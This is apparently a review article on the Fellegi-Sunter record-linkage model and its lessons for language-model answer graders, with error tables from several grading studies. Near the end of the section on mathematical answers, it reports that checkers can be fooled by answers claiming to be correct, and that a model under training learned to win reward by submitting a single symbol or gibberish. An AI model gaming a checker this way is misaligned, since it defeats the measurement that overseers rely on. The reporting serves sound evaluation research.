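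Newcombe's team treated each agreement or disagreement as evidence of a certain strength. If both records give British Columbia as the birthplace of husband and wife, the evidence is weak, because many couples in the files would agree on that by accident. If both give Switzerland for him and New Zealand for her, it is strong. The strength of a result is

$$\log_2 p_L - \log_2 p_F$$

where p_L is how often the result occurs in linked pairs and p_F is how often it occurs in pairs that came together by accident. Logarithms allow the program to add the strengths up. A total of 4 means odds of 16 to 1 in favor of a link, and 10 means about 1,000 to 1.

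The computer compared only pairs whose surnames had the same phonetic code (Ayad and Ayot both become A300), a shortcut now called blocking. It found about 98.3% of the possible links, and about 0.7% of its links were false. In a sample with 2,174 genuine links, adding people's ages cut false links from 26 to 4, even though age was an unreliable field.

### The Fellegi-Sunter model

*A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) turned this procedure into a formal model that is still the standard one. The model first replaces the two records with a list of comparison results, the comparison vector γ. For two names, the vector might be "surname agrees, forename agrees, middle name disagrees". The model uses nothing else from the records, so a difference that no comparison captures can't affect the result.

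Each vector has two probabilities. The probability of seeing γ when the records describe the same person is m(γ), and the probability of seeing it when they describe different people is u(γ). A single field has an m-probability and a u-probability too. Its m-probability is the chance that the field agrees in a true match, which is below 1 because records contain errors. Its u-probability is the chance that it agrees in a non-match. The weight of a vector is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

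$$W(\gamma) = \log_2 \frac{m(\gamma)}{u(\gamma)}$$

If the fields are independent within matches and within non-matches, W is the sum of one weight per field. A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u), and a field that disagrees adds log₂((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative. A field missing from either record adds nothing.

The same arithmetic works on answers. Suppose the reference answer is "George H. W. Bush" and the candidate answer is "George W. Bush", his son. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

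| Field | m | u | Result | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | agrees | 95 | +6.57 |
| Forename | 0.90 | 0.10 | agrees | 9 | +3.17 |
| Middle name | 0.90 | 0.05 | disagrees | 0.105 | −3.25 |

The ratios multiply to 90 and the weights add up to 6.49, so the evidence favors a match by 90 to 1 even though the match is false.

Fellegi and Sunter allow three decisions: a link, a non-link, and a possible link, which a person reviews. The user sets two error targets in advance: the share of non-matching pairs that the program may link, and the share of matching pairs that it may reject. The program ranks all possible vectors from highest to lowest m/u. It links vectors from the top until their u-probabilities add up to the first target, and rejects vectors from the bottom until their m-probabilities add up to the second. The two stopping points are the thresholds,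 and pairs whose vectors fall between them are possible links.

Three fields give eight possible vectors. The table ranks them using the values above and targets of 0.15% for false links and 1% for missed links.

| Surname | Forename | Middle name | Share of matches | Share of non-matches | m/u | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | agrees | agrees | 76.95% | 0.005% | 15,390 | link |
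| agrees | differs | agrees | 8.55% | 0.045% | 190 | link |
| agrees | agrees | differs | 8.55% | 0.095% | 90 | link |
| differs | agrees | agrees | 4.05% | 0.495% | 8.2 | review |
| agrees | differs | differs | 0.95% | 0.855% | 1.1 | review |
| differs | differs | agrees | 0.45% | 4.455% | 0.10 | non-link |
| differs | agrees | differs | 0.45% | 9.405% | 0.05 | non-link |
| differs | differs | differs | 0.05% | 84.645% | 0.0006 | non-link |

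The two Bushes are in the third row, so the program links them. Lowering the first target to 0.05% would send that row to a person instead. It would also give reviewers more work, because they would see 13.6% of all true matches, up from 5%.

Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule based on the same vectors can meet both targets and send fewer pairs to review. Linking all pairs with vector γ uses up u(γ) of the allowance for false links and settles m(γ) of the true matches, so linking the vectors with the highest m/u first leaves the fewest true matches for people to check. The same argument applies from the bottom of the table, with m and u swapped. If deciding every pair with a given vector would exceed a target, the rule decides only a random share of them.

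The theorem holds whatever share of the pairs are true matches, because one target concerns only matches and the other only non-matches. If the targets are loose enough, no pairs are left for review. Dasylva, Goussanou and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage*, point out that the rule is then an application of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test between two hypotheses.

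This guarantee of optimality covers only the amount of review, not the total number of errors or how serious they are. It also assumes that the user knows m and u. If those values are wrong, the program still produces a ranking and two thresholds, but the real error rates can be far from the targets.

Strict matching rules can also reject many correct links. Scheuren and Oh, in *Fiddling Around with Nonmatches and Mismatches*, studied 90,815 links between a 1973 US population survey and Social Security records, and estimated that 1,853 were false. Requiring agreement on surname, age, race, sex and month of birth would have cut the false links to 18, but it would also have rejected 12,686 correct ones, about one in seven.

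### Estimating the probabilities

One way to estimate m and u is from known name frequencies, which give more weight to agreement on rare names. Suppose a share p of the population has a certain name. Two records of the same person will both show it with a probability of about p, and records of two unrelated people will both show it with a probability of about p². The ratio is 1/p, so agreement is worth 50 to 1 for a name that one person in 50 has, and 10,000 to 1 for a name that one in 10,000 has. Binette and Steorts give the example that two records that agree on "Xander" are more likely to match than two that agree on "John". Using a single m and u for all forenames averages over this difference.

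The other way estimates m and u from the files themselves, even when nobody knows which pairs match. Fellegi and Sunter worked out the case of three fields, where the observed rates of agreement give seven equations in seven unknowns: an m and a u for each field, and the number of matches. Winkler in 1988 and Jaro in 1989 independently proposed using the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which can handle more fields. Jaro applied it to a trial census in Tampa, Florida.

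The algorithm starts from a guess for every m and u and for π, the share of pairs that match. It then computes, for each pair *i*, the probability that the pair is a match:

$$g_i = \frac{\pi\, m(\gamma_i)}{\pi\, m(\gamma_i) + (1-\pi)\, u(\gamma_i)}$$

Next it re-estimates the probabilities and counts each pair as a fraction g_i of a match. If γ_ik is 1 when field *k* agrees in pair *i* and 0 when it doesn't, the new values are

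$$m_k = \frac{\sum_i g_i\,\gamma_{ik}}{\sum_i g_i} \qquad u_k = \frac{\sum_i (1-g_i)\,\gamma_{ik}}{\sum_i (1-g_i)}$$

and the new π is the average of the g_i. The program repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

The algorithm needs no pairs labeled as true matches. It splits the record pairs into two groups so that, within each group, agreement on one field appears independent of agreement on the others. The user then treats the group with more agreement as the matches. If agreement is not independent within the true matches and within the non-matches, the groups may correspond to something else, such as whether two records belong to members of the same family. The method uses a latent class model, which can also estimate the error rates of graders.

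Labeled pairs avoid this problem but take time to produce, and language models now do some of the labeling. In *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (2026), matching programs trained on a language model's labels had an average F1 of 0.937, compared with 0.916 for the same programs trained on human labels and 0.894 for programs that engineers configured. F1 here combines the share of declared matches that are right with the share of true matches found, and does not measure word overlap.

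### Why the Bush example goes wrong

A ratio of 90 would not be enough to link two records picked at random. The British Columbia files contain about 3.9 billion possible pairs of a birth and a marriage, and at most one in 114,000 is a match. A ratio of 90 improves those odds only to about 1 in 1,300. *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty* (Briscolini, Di Consiglio and colleagues, 2017) notes that non-matches always far outnumber matches when two files are compared. These low starting odds guard against false matches in record linkage, but a grader lacks that protection. If half of a model's answers are correct, a ratio of 90 means a 98.9% probability that the answer being graded is correct.

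Multiplying 95 by 9 counts some evidence twice, which inflates the total of 90. It assumes that two different people who share a surname are no more likely than any other two people to share a forename, but relatives share surnames and reuse forenames. If half of the non-matching pairs with the surname Bush also agreed on George, the forename ratio would fall from 9 to 1.8, and the total from 90 to 18.

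This assumption, called conditional independence, also causes problems in official statistics, where Dasylva and colleagues report that it has biased estimates, citing forenames and surnames as an example. Fellegi, in *Tutorial on the Fellegi-Sunter Model for Record Linkage*, uses the example of forename and sex. Two records that agree on a female forename will nearly always agree on sex, so the second agreement adds almost no evidence of a match. He suggests combining the two fields into one. A more general remedy is to add terms for the dependence between fields, but the model may then have more unknowns than the data can determine, however large the files are.

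Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage would be robust to dependence between fields if the records held enough identifying information. Binette and Steorts cite a 2019 comparison by Xu and colleagues that supports this. Modeling the dependence improved accuracy when the fields distinguished people poorly and made little difference when they distinguished them well. Short answers have few fields, so they are probably closer to the first case.

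Even after the correction, the odds are 18 to 1 in favor of a false match. The larger fault is the choice of u. A value of 0.01 for surnames is reasonable for two people picked at random, but a language model doesn't pick its wrong answers at random. When asked who was US president during the 1991 Gulf War, a model that gets it wrong is likely to name the other President Bush.

Suppose that 60% of wrong answers to such questions have the right surname and 60% have the right forename, with the other values as before. The ratio becomes

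$$\frac{0.95}{0.60} \times \frac{0.90}{0.60} \times \frac{0.10}{0.95} = 0.25$$

which is 4 to 1 against a match. The two names are the same as before, and only the wrong answers used for comparison have changed. Among random people, the surname does most of the work of telling matches from non-matches. Among plausible errors it does very little, and the middle name decides the case. The u-probabilities for a grader should therefore come from wrong answers that models actually give.

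In the data Scheuren and Oh studied, clerks searched by hand for survey respondents' missing Social Security numbers and usually returned a number only if the surname and age roughly agreed. Even false links from these searches therefore usually agreed on surname and age, so Scheuren and Oh fitted a separate model for them that did not count those two fields as evidence.

### What carries over to grading

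Applying Fellegi and Sunter's model to graders is an inference, because they did not develop it for test answers. A false link corresponds to a false acceptance, and a missed link to a false rejection. If no pairs are set aside for review, the share of non-matches that are linked is one minus specificity, and the share of matches that are rejected is one minus sensitivity.

Weights are useful for answers that have natural parts, such as names, dates and addresses. They justify treating a wrong year as worse than a missing day, since a disagreement has a negative weight and a missing field has none. Frequency weights should reflect how common a value is among wrong answers to the same question. "Weghorst" is a rare surname, so two records that share it probably describe one person, but it may be a common wrong guess when the question is about Dutch goals at the 2022 World Cup.

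The review zone may be the part of record linkage most useful for automated grading. Many graders have to give a mark even when the evidence is balanced. SimpleQA has a third mark, "not attempted", but it describes the candidate answer rather than the grader's uncertainty. If a language-model grader gives a probability as well as a mark, its users can set two thresholds and have people review the answers whose probabilities fall between them.

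The thresholds can be calculated from the losses assigned to errors and manual review, as the statistician Benjamin Tepping proposed for records in 1968. For example, checking an answer by hand might have a loss of 1, and a wrong mark of either kind a loss of 20. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, the expected loss is 20(1−*p*) for accepting it and 20*p* for rejecting it. Review has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between 0.05 and 0.95. If false acceptances do more harm on a benchmark, assigning them a larger loss raises the upper threshold. Unlike Fellegi and Sunter's theorem, this calculation needs an estimate of how many answers are correct, and the probabilities have to be accurate.

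Explicit error targets also carry over from record linkage to grading. Benchmark makers could decide how many false acceptances and false rejections they can tolerate before they choose a grader, instead of measuring the errors afterwards. When birth records are linked to marriage records, each birth can belong to only one marriage, so decisions about different pairs constrain each other. The basic model ignores this constraint, but the problem doesn't arise for a grader that compares each answer with a single reference.

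Record linkage's idea of a match does not carry over to answer grading. Two records either describe the same person or they don't, whatever the researcher wants to know, and if A matches B then B matches A. Answer equivalence depends on the question and can hold in only one direction, since a full date includes the year but a year alone doesn't give the full date.

The question can change which fields matter. If it asks who was president during the Gulf War, the middle name matters because it distinguishes George H. W. Bush from his son, George W. Bush. If it asks for "a US president called Bush", both are right, and a grader that gives the middle name a large weight will wrongly reject correct answers. No single set of m and u values works for both questions. A grader could have separate values for each type of question, much as PEDANTS has separate rules, but each type would need its own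 labeled answers.

Linkage projects also have to define a match, but they do it once, whereas a grader may need a new rule for each question. In its study of French companies, *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies one rule to every pair: branches of one company are the same entity, and separate legal companies within a group are different entities.

### Language models as record matchers

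A language model can match two records without explicit fields or weights by reading both and deciding whether they describe the same thing. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) tested this on records of people, companies and ships from sanctions lists and other public registers. Their dataset has 755,540 labeled pairs from 293 sources. They compared language models with the statistical matcher that OpenSanctions, a sanctions database, used in production. The matcher combines 18 measures of similarity. None of the language models is at the frontier now. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the paper's error counts.

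| Matcher | F1 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions matcher | 91.3% | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 95.2% | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 97.8% | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

F1 obscures most of the differences between the matchers. About 77% of the pairs are matches, so a program that declared every pair a match would have an F1 of 87%. The production matcher scores only four points higher, and it accepts over 60% of the non-matches. GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.5 have nearly the same F1 but make opposite errors. Sensitivity is probably overestimated for every matcher, because a third of the pairs are matches that the database created automatically when analysts merged two related records.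 These pairs don't affect specificity, which is calculated only from non-matches.

The production matcher's low specificity was partly deliberate. OpenSanctions set a low threshold to catch every possible match and left analysts to remove the false ones, which in effect created a very wide review zone. But some false matches scored near the top of the scale. Two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons are both called Khalid Mehmood, and the matcher gave the pair 0.98 although their national ID numbers and fathers' names differ. The language models instead missed matches between names in different scripts, such as Latin and Cyrillic, and treated small data-entry errors, such as a date off by one, as proof of different people.

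The non-matches in this dataset are hard because the database had already filtered out pairs with nothing in common. *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?* (Shrestha, 2026) tested matching between two online shops with easier non-matches, made by pairing products at random. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 0.948, and a simple rule based on shared words had 0.950. Both made almost no false matches, as expected when the non-matches are random. Shrestha also cites a test by Bopardikar and colleagues on a version of the data with about eight non-matches for every match, where a language model had an F1 of 0.849. The imbalance accounts for at least some of that drop.

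Shrestha then revised the prompt to tell the model to rely more on product codes. On a small sample, the new prompt fixed 28 of 67 known errors and broke only one of 50 other cases, but on all 2,194 pairs it reduced F1 to 0.914. A grading prompt tuned on a small set of known mistakes could fail in the same way.

Language models also judge the decisions of other matching programs, and their accuracy depends on whether they are shown the program's decision. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had three models score such decisions from 0 to 10 and measured how often a correct decision scored higher than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. When the judge saw the program's decision, the figure ranged from 0.12 to 0.87. When the judge saw only the two entries and decided for itself whether they matched, the figure was 0.98 to 1.00 for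 one program's pairs from general databases and 0.93 to 0.95 for medical terms.

These figures are less clear-cut than they look, because hiding the decision also changed the task and the non-matches were again random pairs. The judges' scores also correlated strongly with those of two human annotators, at 0.86 to 0.92, which is hard to reconcile with the low figures. Reversing the displayed decision moved the score by more than two points in 53% to 99% of pairs, but a good judge should change its score when a right decision becomes a wrong one. Still, it seems safer for a second grader not to see the first one's mark. The models could also make mistakes when no decision was shown. One was 8/10 confident that the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* and the whole film series were the same thing, because the entries had the same name and director.

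Records with little information cause another kind of false match. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) describes a sparse record that fits two different entities, one in Portland and one in Seattle. None of its fields conflicts with either entity, so most matchers match it to both. A grader given Smith and colleagues' standard prompt, which told models to declare a match unless they found a conflict, would accept the ambiguous answer "George Bush" for the same reason.

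A language model may also accept matches more readily when it sees more examples of the entity it is matching. Han and colleagues asked models whether a new record belonged to a company, keeping that record the same while showing them between one and sixteen verified records of the company. With sixteen records instead of one, the false match rate for companies with similar names rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points in six open models, by 24.0 in Claude Sonnet 5 and by 22.0 in Claude Haiku 5.5. The largest rise was in Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, from 4.5% to 36.8%.

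The models also accepted many more true matches, but they became only slightly better at telling true matches from false ones. The extra records mainly made them more willing to accept any match. Length wasn't the cause, since repeating one record sixteen times reduced false matches in five of the six open models. A single wrong record among the verified ones increased false matches further. When Han and colleagues replaced one of four records with a record from another company, Qwen3-32B's acceptance of that company's other records rose from 33.0% to 64.9%. The leniency did not appear in Czech and Bulgarian data, where one record with a full address was enough to identify the company.

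A long list of aliases for an answer resembles a company with sixteen records, so it may make a language-model grader more willing to accept near misses, and one bad alias may lead the grader to accept others. Han and colleagues did not test this on answers. As a remedy for company matching, they set the threshold using labeled pairs instead of accepting any match that the model rated more likely than not. In a test on companies with confusable names, one such threshold raised the share of true matches found by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1 in five of the six open models, with no detectable loss of precision.

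## How accurate present graders are

In August 2026, Feng and colleagues tested nine graders on the same 998 answers. Their paper examines how grading errors can change which estimate of a model's confidence looks best. The answers come from Wang and colleagues' dataset, in which five now-outdated systems answered questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Two people marked 400 of the answers against the facts, and a third settled their 44 disagreements. The final marks were 272 correct, 112 incorrect and 16 that gave no answer or that nobody could decide. The team weighted the marks to represent all 998 answers.

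Some graders give scores between 0 and 1, so the paper measures errors as averages. A grader's strict error is the average amount by which its scores for correct answers fall short of 1. Its lenient error is the average score it gives to wrong answers. If a grader gives only 0 or 1, these errors equal one minus sensitivity and one minus specificity, so subtracting both from 1 gives Youden's J. The J column below is calculated this way for every grader. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, and guessing would give 0.5.

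| Grader | Strict error | Lenient error | J | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Token F1 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Containment | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| BEM | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| PEDANTS | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Language model, five-point scale | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Language model, score from 0 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
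| Language model, correct or incorrect | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| FactForm | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

Exact match accepted almost no wrong answers but rejected about four in five correct ones. The trained equivalence models, BEM and PEDANTS, erred mainly by accepting wrong answers. The three language-model graders that do ordinary answer matching were much more accurate than exact match or the trained models, but they still rejected too many correct answers. FactForm, the team's own grader, wrongly rejected at most half as many correct answers as those three did. It also accepted more wrong answers than the plain correct-or-incorrect grader, which could therefore be the better choice for a test where false acceptances do more harm than false rejections.

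### How FactForm works

While developing FactForm, Feng and colleagues found that a language model grading against a reference list wrongly rejects answers much more often than it wrongly accepts them. On 624 development answers, a correct-or-incorrect grader made 66 false rejections and 5 false acceptances, mostly where the references were incomplete. FactForm therefore accepts answers that match the reference and looks for other evidence only when there is no match.

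To gather evidence, a language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches based only on the question, so a wrong answer can't steer the search towards pages that seem to support it. A program collects about 4,000 characters of text from the results, and the model condenses that text into a short note. The same note works for every model's answer to that question. In the test, the notes settled 786 of the 998 questions.

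The grader then reads the question, references, note and answer, and fills in a form with fixed options. It records whether the answer commits to one candidate and how that candidate relates to the references. If the two don't match, it also records whether the note supports or contradicts the answer. If the note does neither, the grader uses its own knowledge. A program turns these choices into a score.

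| What the form records | Score |
|---|---|
| No real answer | 0 |
| Several candidates | 0.25 |
| Equivalent to a reference, or consistent and more specific | 1 |
| No match, but the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Coarser than the reference, note silent | 0.85 |
| Partial, note silent | 0.6 |
| Different, note silent | 0.75, 0.5 or 0 if the grader believes the answer correct, is unsure, or believes it incorrect |

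If the answer also contains a false statement about the very thing asked, the program multiplies the score by 0.25. Finally, it mixes in the grader's own estimate *h* of the probability that the answer is correct. With *B* as the score from the form, the final score is

$$s = 0.9B + 0.1h$$

The small share for *h* separates answers that took the same path through the form. Without it, AUROC falls from 0.985 to 0.949.

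One question asks for the largest city in Ohio. The correct answer is Columbus, but the reference list still has Cleveland, so the plain correct-or-incorrect grader gave "Columbus" a score of 0. FactForm classed the answer as different from the reference, found that the note supported it, and gave it a 1. A bad note can also lead FactForm to accept a wrong answer. Another question asks which number on the Beaufort scale equates to a gale. The reference is 8, but FactForm gave "9" a score of 0.98 because of a loosely worded note that a gale spans forces 8 and 9.

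The team set the scores in the form by hand, but the result barely depends on them, since FactForm also beat the plain graders with each of 729 alternative sets of values. The note matters more, but even without it FactForm had a lower average error than the plain graders. One likely reason is that the plain graders' prompts restricted them to the supplied evidence, whereas FactForm may fall back on the model's background knowledge. With two runs of each grader, the extra steps raise the cost per answer from about $0.0008 to $0.0034.

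### Answer matching, multiple choice and judging without a reference

Chandak and colleagues reported in July 2025 that answer matching had become about as reliable as human marking. They first tested it on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, with answers from the model Qwen2.5-7B. Their standard of truth was Math-Verify, a program that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equal. They measured agreement with Scott's π:

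$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P_o is the share of answers on which two sets of marks agree. P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given the share of answers marked correct, averaged over the two sets. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and a π of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

| Method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
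| Reference-free judging, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

When given the reference answer, Qwen3-1.7B agreed with the program far more than DeepSeek-V3 did without it, even though DeepSeek-V3 is nearly 400 times larger. Multiple choice agreed with the program least because it is an easier task. In 85% of the disagreements, the model being tested picked the right option for a problem it could not solve without the options.

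The correct answer can sometimes be identified from the options alone. A small model trained on the answer options without the questions chose correctly 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam benchmark where guessing would get 10%. In one physics item, the correct option was "0" and the other nine all had units.

Measuring a grader's accuracy on questions answered in words requires human markers. In one study, two of the researchers marked about 800 answers from four models on MMLU-Pro, and about as many on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions. Recent language models given the reference answer agreed with a human marker about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even the small Qwen3-4B came close. Multiple choice and judging without a reference agreed with the human markers much less. When DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini judged without references, over 80% of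 their errors were wrong answers marked as correct.

The change of method also reordered the team's rankings of the 17 models. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Google's Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro when they had to write their own answers, while several small proprietary chat models rose. These models are old, but the cause, a gap between recognizing an answer and producing one, could also affect newer models. The choice among three language models to do the matching had no statistically significant effect on the ranking.

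### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Chandak and colleagues found that a language model given a reference answer grades about as well as a person, while Feng and colleagues found that it rejects a fifth of correct answers. The most likely explanation is that the two studies define "correct" differently. Chandak and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the reference, since few people could judge graduate science questions any other way. Feng and colleagues had people check whether the answer was true.

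The second paper estimates that about 642 of the 998 answers are factually correct, and that Wang and colleagues' reference-based human labels mark about 144 of those incorrect. A grader that reproduced these labels perfectly would have a strict error of 0.22 and a lenient error of 0.06 when judged on the facts. The plain correct-or-incorrect grader had a strict error of 0.20 and a lenient error of 0.03, so it was at least as accurate as people who marked against the references, as expected from the first study.

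The figure of a fifth is also higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the dataset labels half of the test answers as incorrect, and about 30% of those are true. If it labeled 80% of a model's answers as correct, with the same error rates, it would wrongly reject only about 7% of the model's correct answers.

Question filtering probably widened the gap between the studies. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that both markers judged to be specific and to have a single right answer, which left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 of the 198 in GPQA-Diamond. This filtering removed many of the cases in which a grader can follow the reference faithfully and still reject a true answer. They measured agreement only on the questions they kept, so the size of the effect is unknown.

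Feng and colleagues provide more direct evidence about incomplete references, using 26 development answers that were true but disagreed with the references. Language models that saw only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while models that saw retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. But when they added FactForm's notes to the plain graders' prompts in the main test, the average of the graders' strict and lenient errors fell only from about 0.11 to just under 0.10, compared with 0.08 for FactForm. Having the retrieved facts explains part of FactForm's lead, and the rest comes from how it uses them.

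A stronger grader does not seem to remove the problem. The team repeated the test with GPT-6.1 Terra, which declined to mark many answers under the plain prompts. On the 285 answers it marked under every prompt, its average error was 0.05 with the plain prompts and 0.07 with FactForm, a difference that could be due to chance. But these answers were easier, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model used for the main results, also had errors of only 0.05 to 0.06 on them with either method.

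FactForm seems most useful where the references are out of date or incomplete. On part of the development data, the plain correct-or-incorrect grader had a lower average error than FactForm (0.046 against 0.069). Plain answer matching uses fewer resources and is hard to improve on when the references are complete.

### Mathematical answers

Math-Verify, which the MATH test used as ground truth, also makes mistakes. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often it and two similar programs reject correct answers. They collected 8,000 answers to problems from four mathematical datasets and had GPT-4o compare each with the reference answer. Two people then marked 1,000 answers, including some to general science questions, and agreed closely with GPT-4o. The table gives each program's sensitivity on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained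 to reason at length.

| Program | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

VERL does worst because it mainly compares strings, while the other two can interpret formulas. Even those two can reject "45°" when the reference is π/4, although the question asks for an angle. General science answers are even harder to grade because they vary more in form.

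At least 98% of the answers that the programs accepted were correct, but this figure doesn't measure specificity, the share of wrong answers that a program rejects. Suppose that 90% of a model's answers are correct, and a program accepts 95% of those. If 99% of everything it accepts is correct, it still accepts about 9% of the wrong answers. The 99% stays high because only 10% of the model's answers are wrong.

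Math-Verify can also wrongly accept more complex answers, such as matrices, intervals and piecewise functions. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) sampled 200 such answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, half accepted only by Math-Verify and half only by o3. Two people marked each answer and agreed with each other on 168, of which they judged 93 not equivalent to the reference. They sided with o3 in 94% of the 168 cases, so Math-Verify was right in only about 10 and must have accepted at least 83 wrong answers. The sample gives no error rate, because it includes only disagreements and has equal numbers of each kind, but it shows that Math-Verify's false acceptances are not limited to a few unusual cases.

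A hybrid checker also uses a language model to recheck answers, as TinyV does. On Skywork-OR1, adding a small model trained for checking raised Math-Verify's sensitivity from 0.88 to 0.98, and 98% of the answers the hybrid accepted were correct. The trained model alone had a sensitivity of 0.96.

A checker can grade ordinary answers accurately and still accept answers written to fool it. Huang and colleagues gave language-model checkers deliberately bad answers to 471 problems. The same trained model accepted 22% of answers that opened with text such as an assurance that the answer was correct. xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, accepted 0.2%. The problem also arose unplanned when the team used another trained checker to reward a model during training. The model learned to submit a single symbol such as "{" or long strings of gibberish, which the checker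 rewarded.

### Short answers about images

Benchmarks of questions about images still rely heavily on string comparison. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, July 2026) examined six of these benchmarks. In one case, a model correctly identified the airline of a jet in a photograph as "Air France", but the benchmark marked it wrong because the reference answer was "Airfrance". The paper used a language model to compare about 37,000 answers that the benchmarks had marked wrong, from six models, with their reference answers. The table gives the range for the four open models.

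| Benchmark | Errors that were acceptable answers | Rise in score after correction |
|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA (text in photographs) | 28–48% | 7.5–10.8 points |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 21–32% | 3.4–6.1 points |
| DocVQA (documents) | 19–46% | 1.4–2.9 points |
| InfographicVQA | 7–9% | 1.8–3.7 points |
| ChartQA, human-written | 7–14% | 2.2–3.0 points |
| ChartQA, machine-generated | 0–4% | 0–0.5 points |

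Much of the difference between benchmarks comes from the kinds of answer they require. Among answers marked wrong, about 39% of those with several parts were acceptable, as were 36% of those where the model had to read out text. The figure was about 21% for numbers, dates and yes-or-no answers, which make up most of machine-generated ChartQA.

The audit seems reliable. People reviewed 570 of the rejected answers and found that 97.6% of those the language model had accepted were acceptable. A second language model agreed with the first on 89.5% of all the rejected answers and accepted 33.7% of them, compared with the first model's 31.5%. But neither model saw the images, so they could judge only whether an answer agreed with the reference. The audit also skipped every answer that the benchmarks had marked correct, so it could only raise scores.

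Some results for proprietary models look more dramatic than they are because the samples are small. On DocVQA, 78% of the GPT-5.4 answers counted as errors were acceptable, but that is seven out of nine, from a sample of 200 questions.

The corrections changed the order of the four open models on only two benchmarks, and swapped one adjacent pair on each. Small score differences are still hard to interpret. On TextVQA, the average correction was 4.9 points, and the closest two models were 0.3 points apart. Simple rules for rewriting answers and references recovered about 17% of the false rejections. Most of that gain came from accepting more forms of the reference, which took about 45 seconds of computing for over 166,000 answers.

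### How accuracy varies with the model that wrote the answer

A grader's error rates can change when a different model writes the answers. *Judging the Judges* tested this with 13 graders, including two string-matching methods, on nine models' answers to 400 TriviaQA questions. The best language-model graders agreed with human marks at a Scott's π in the high 0.80s, compared with 0.96 for individual humans against the human majority. Even these graders gave some models scores that differed from the human scores by up to 5 points. Gemma 2B, the worst language-model grader, scored some models too high and others much too low.

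A grader can rank models well even if many of its individual marks are wrong. In *Judging the Judges*, containment had a π of only 0.64, but its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. Its errors lowered the models' scores by similar amounts. The correlation would be less reassuring for two models with nearly equal scores, or for a new model that writes in a different style from the rest.

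Graders can wrongly reject a larger share of correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify's sensitivity averaged 0.92 on answers from two models that reason at length, and was much higher on answers from weaker models. They attribute the difference to harder problems, which only the stronger models solve and whose answers are more complicated to compare. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, used as a grader, accepted far fewer of the correct answers from wordy systems than from terse ones. A grader's sensitivity measured on one model's answers may therefore not apply to another model's.

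A larger grader is not always more accurate. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared GPT-5 with two smaller Qwen models as graders of answers about medical images. The three disagreed on 55 answers, and GPT-5 alone rejected 27 of them. A human expert sided with the Qwen models on 23 of those 27, finding GPT-5 too strict. The sample is small and covers only disputed answers.

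### How repeatable the marks are

Unlike string comparison, a language model may mark the same answer differently when run again. Feng and colleagues ran each language-model grader twice on all 998 answers with the same inputs. The correct-or-incorrect grader's scores differed by 0.018 on average, meaning it reversed its mark on nearly 2% of the answers it marked both times. The average difference was 0.014 for FactForm and up to 0.021 for the other two graders.

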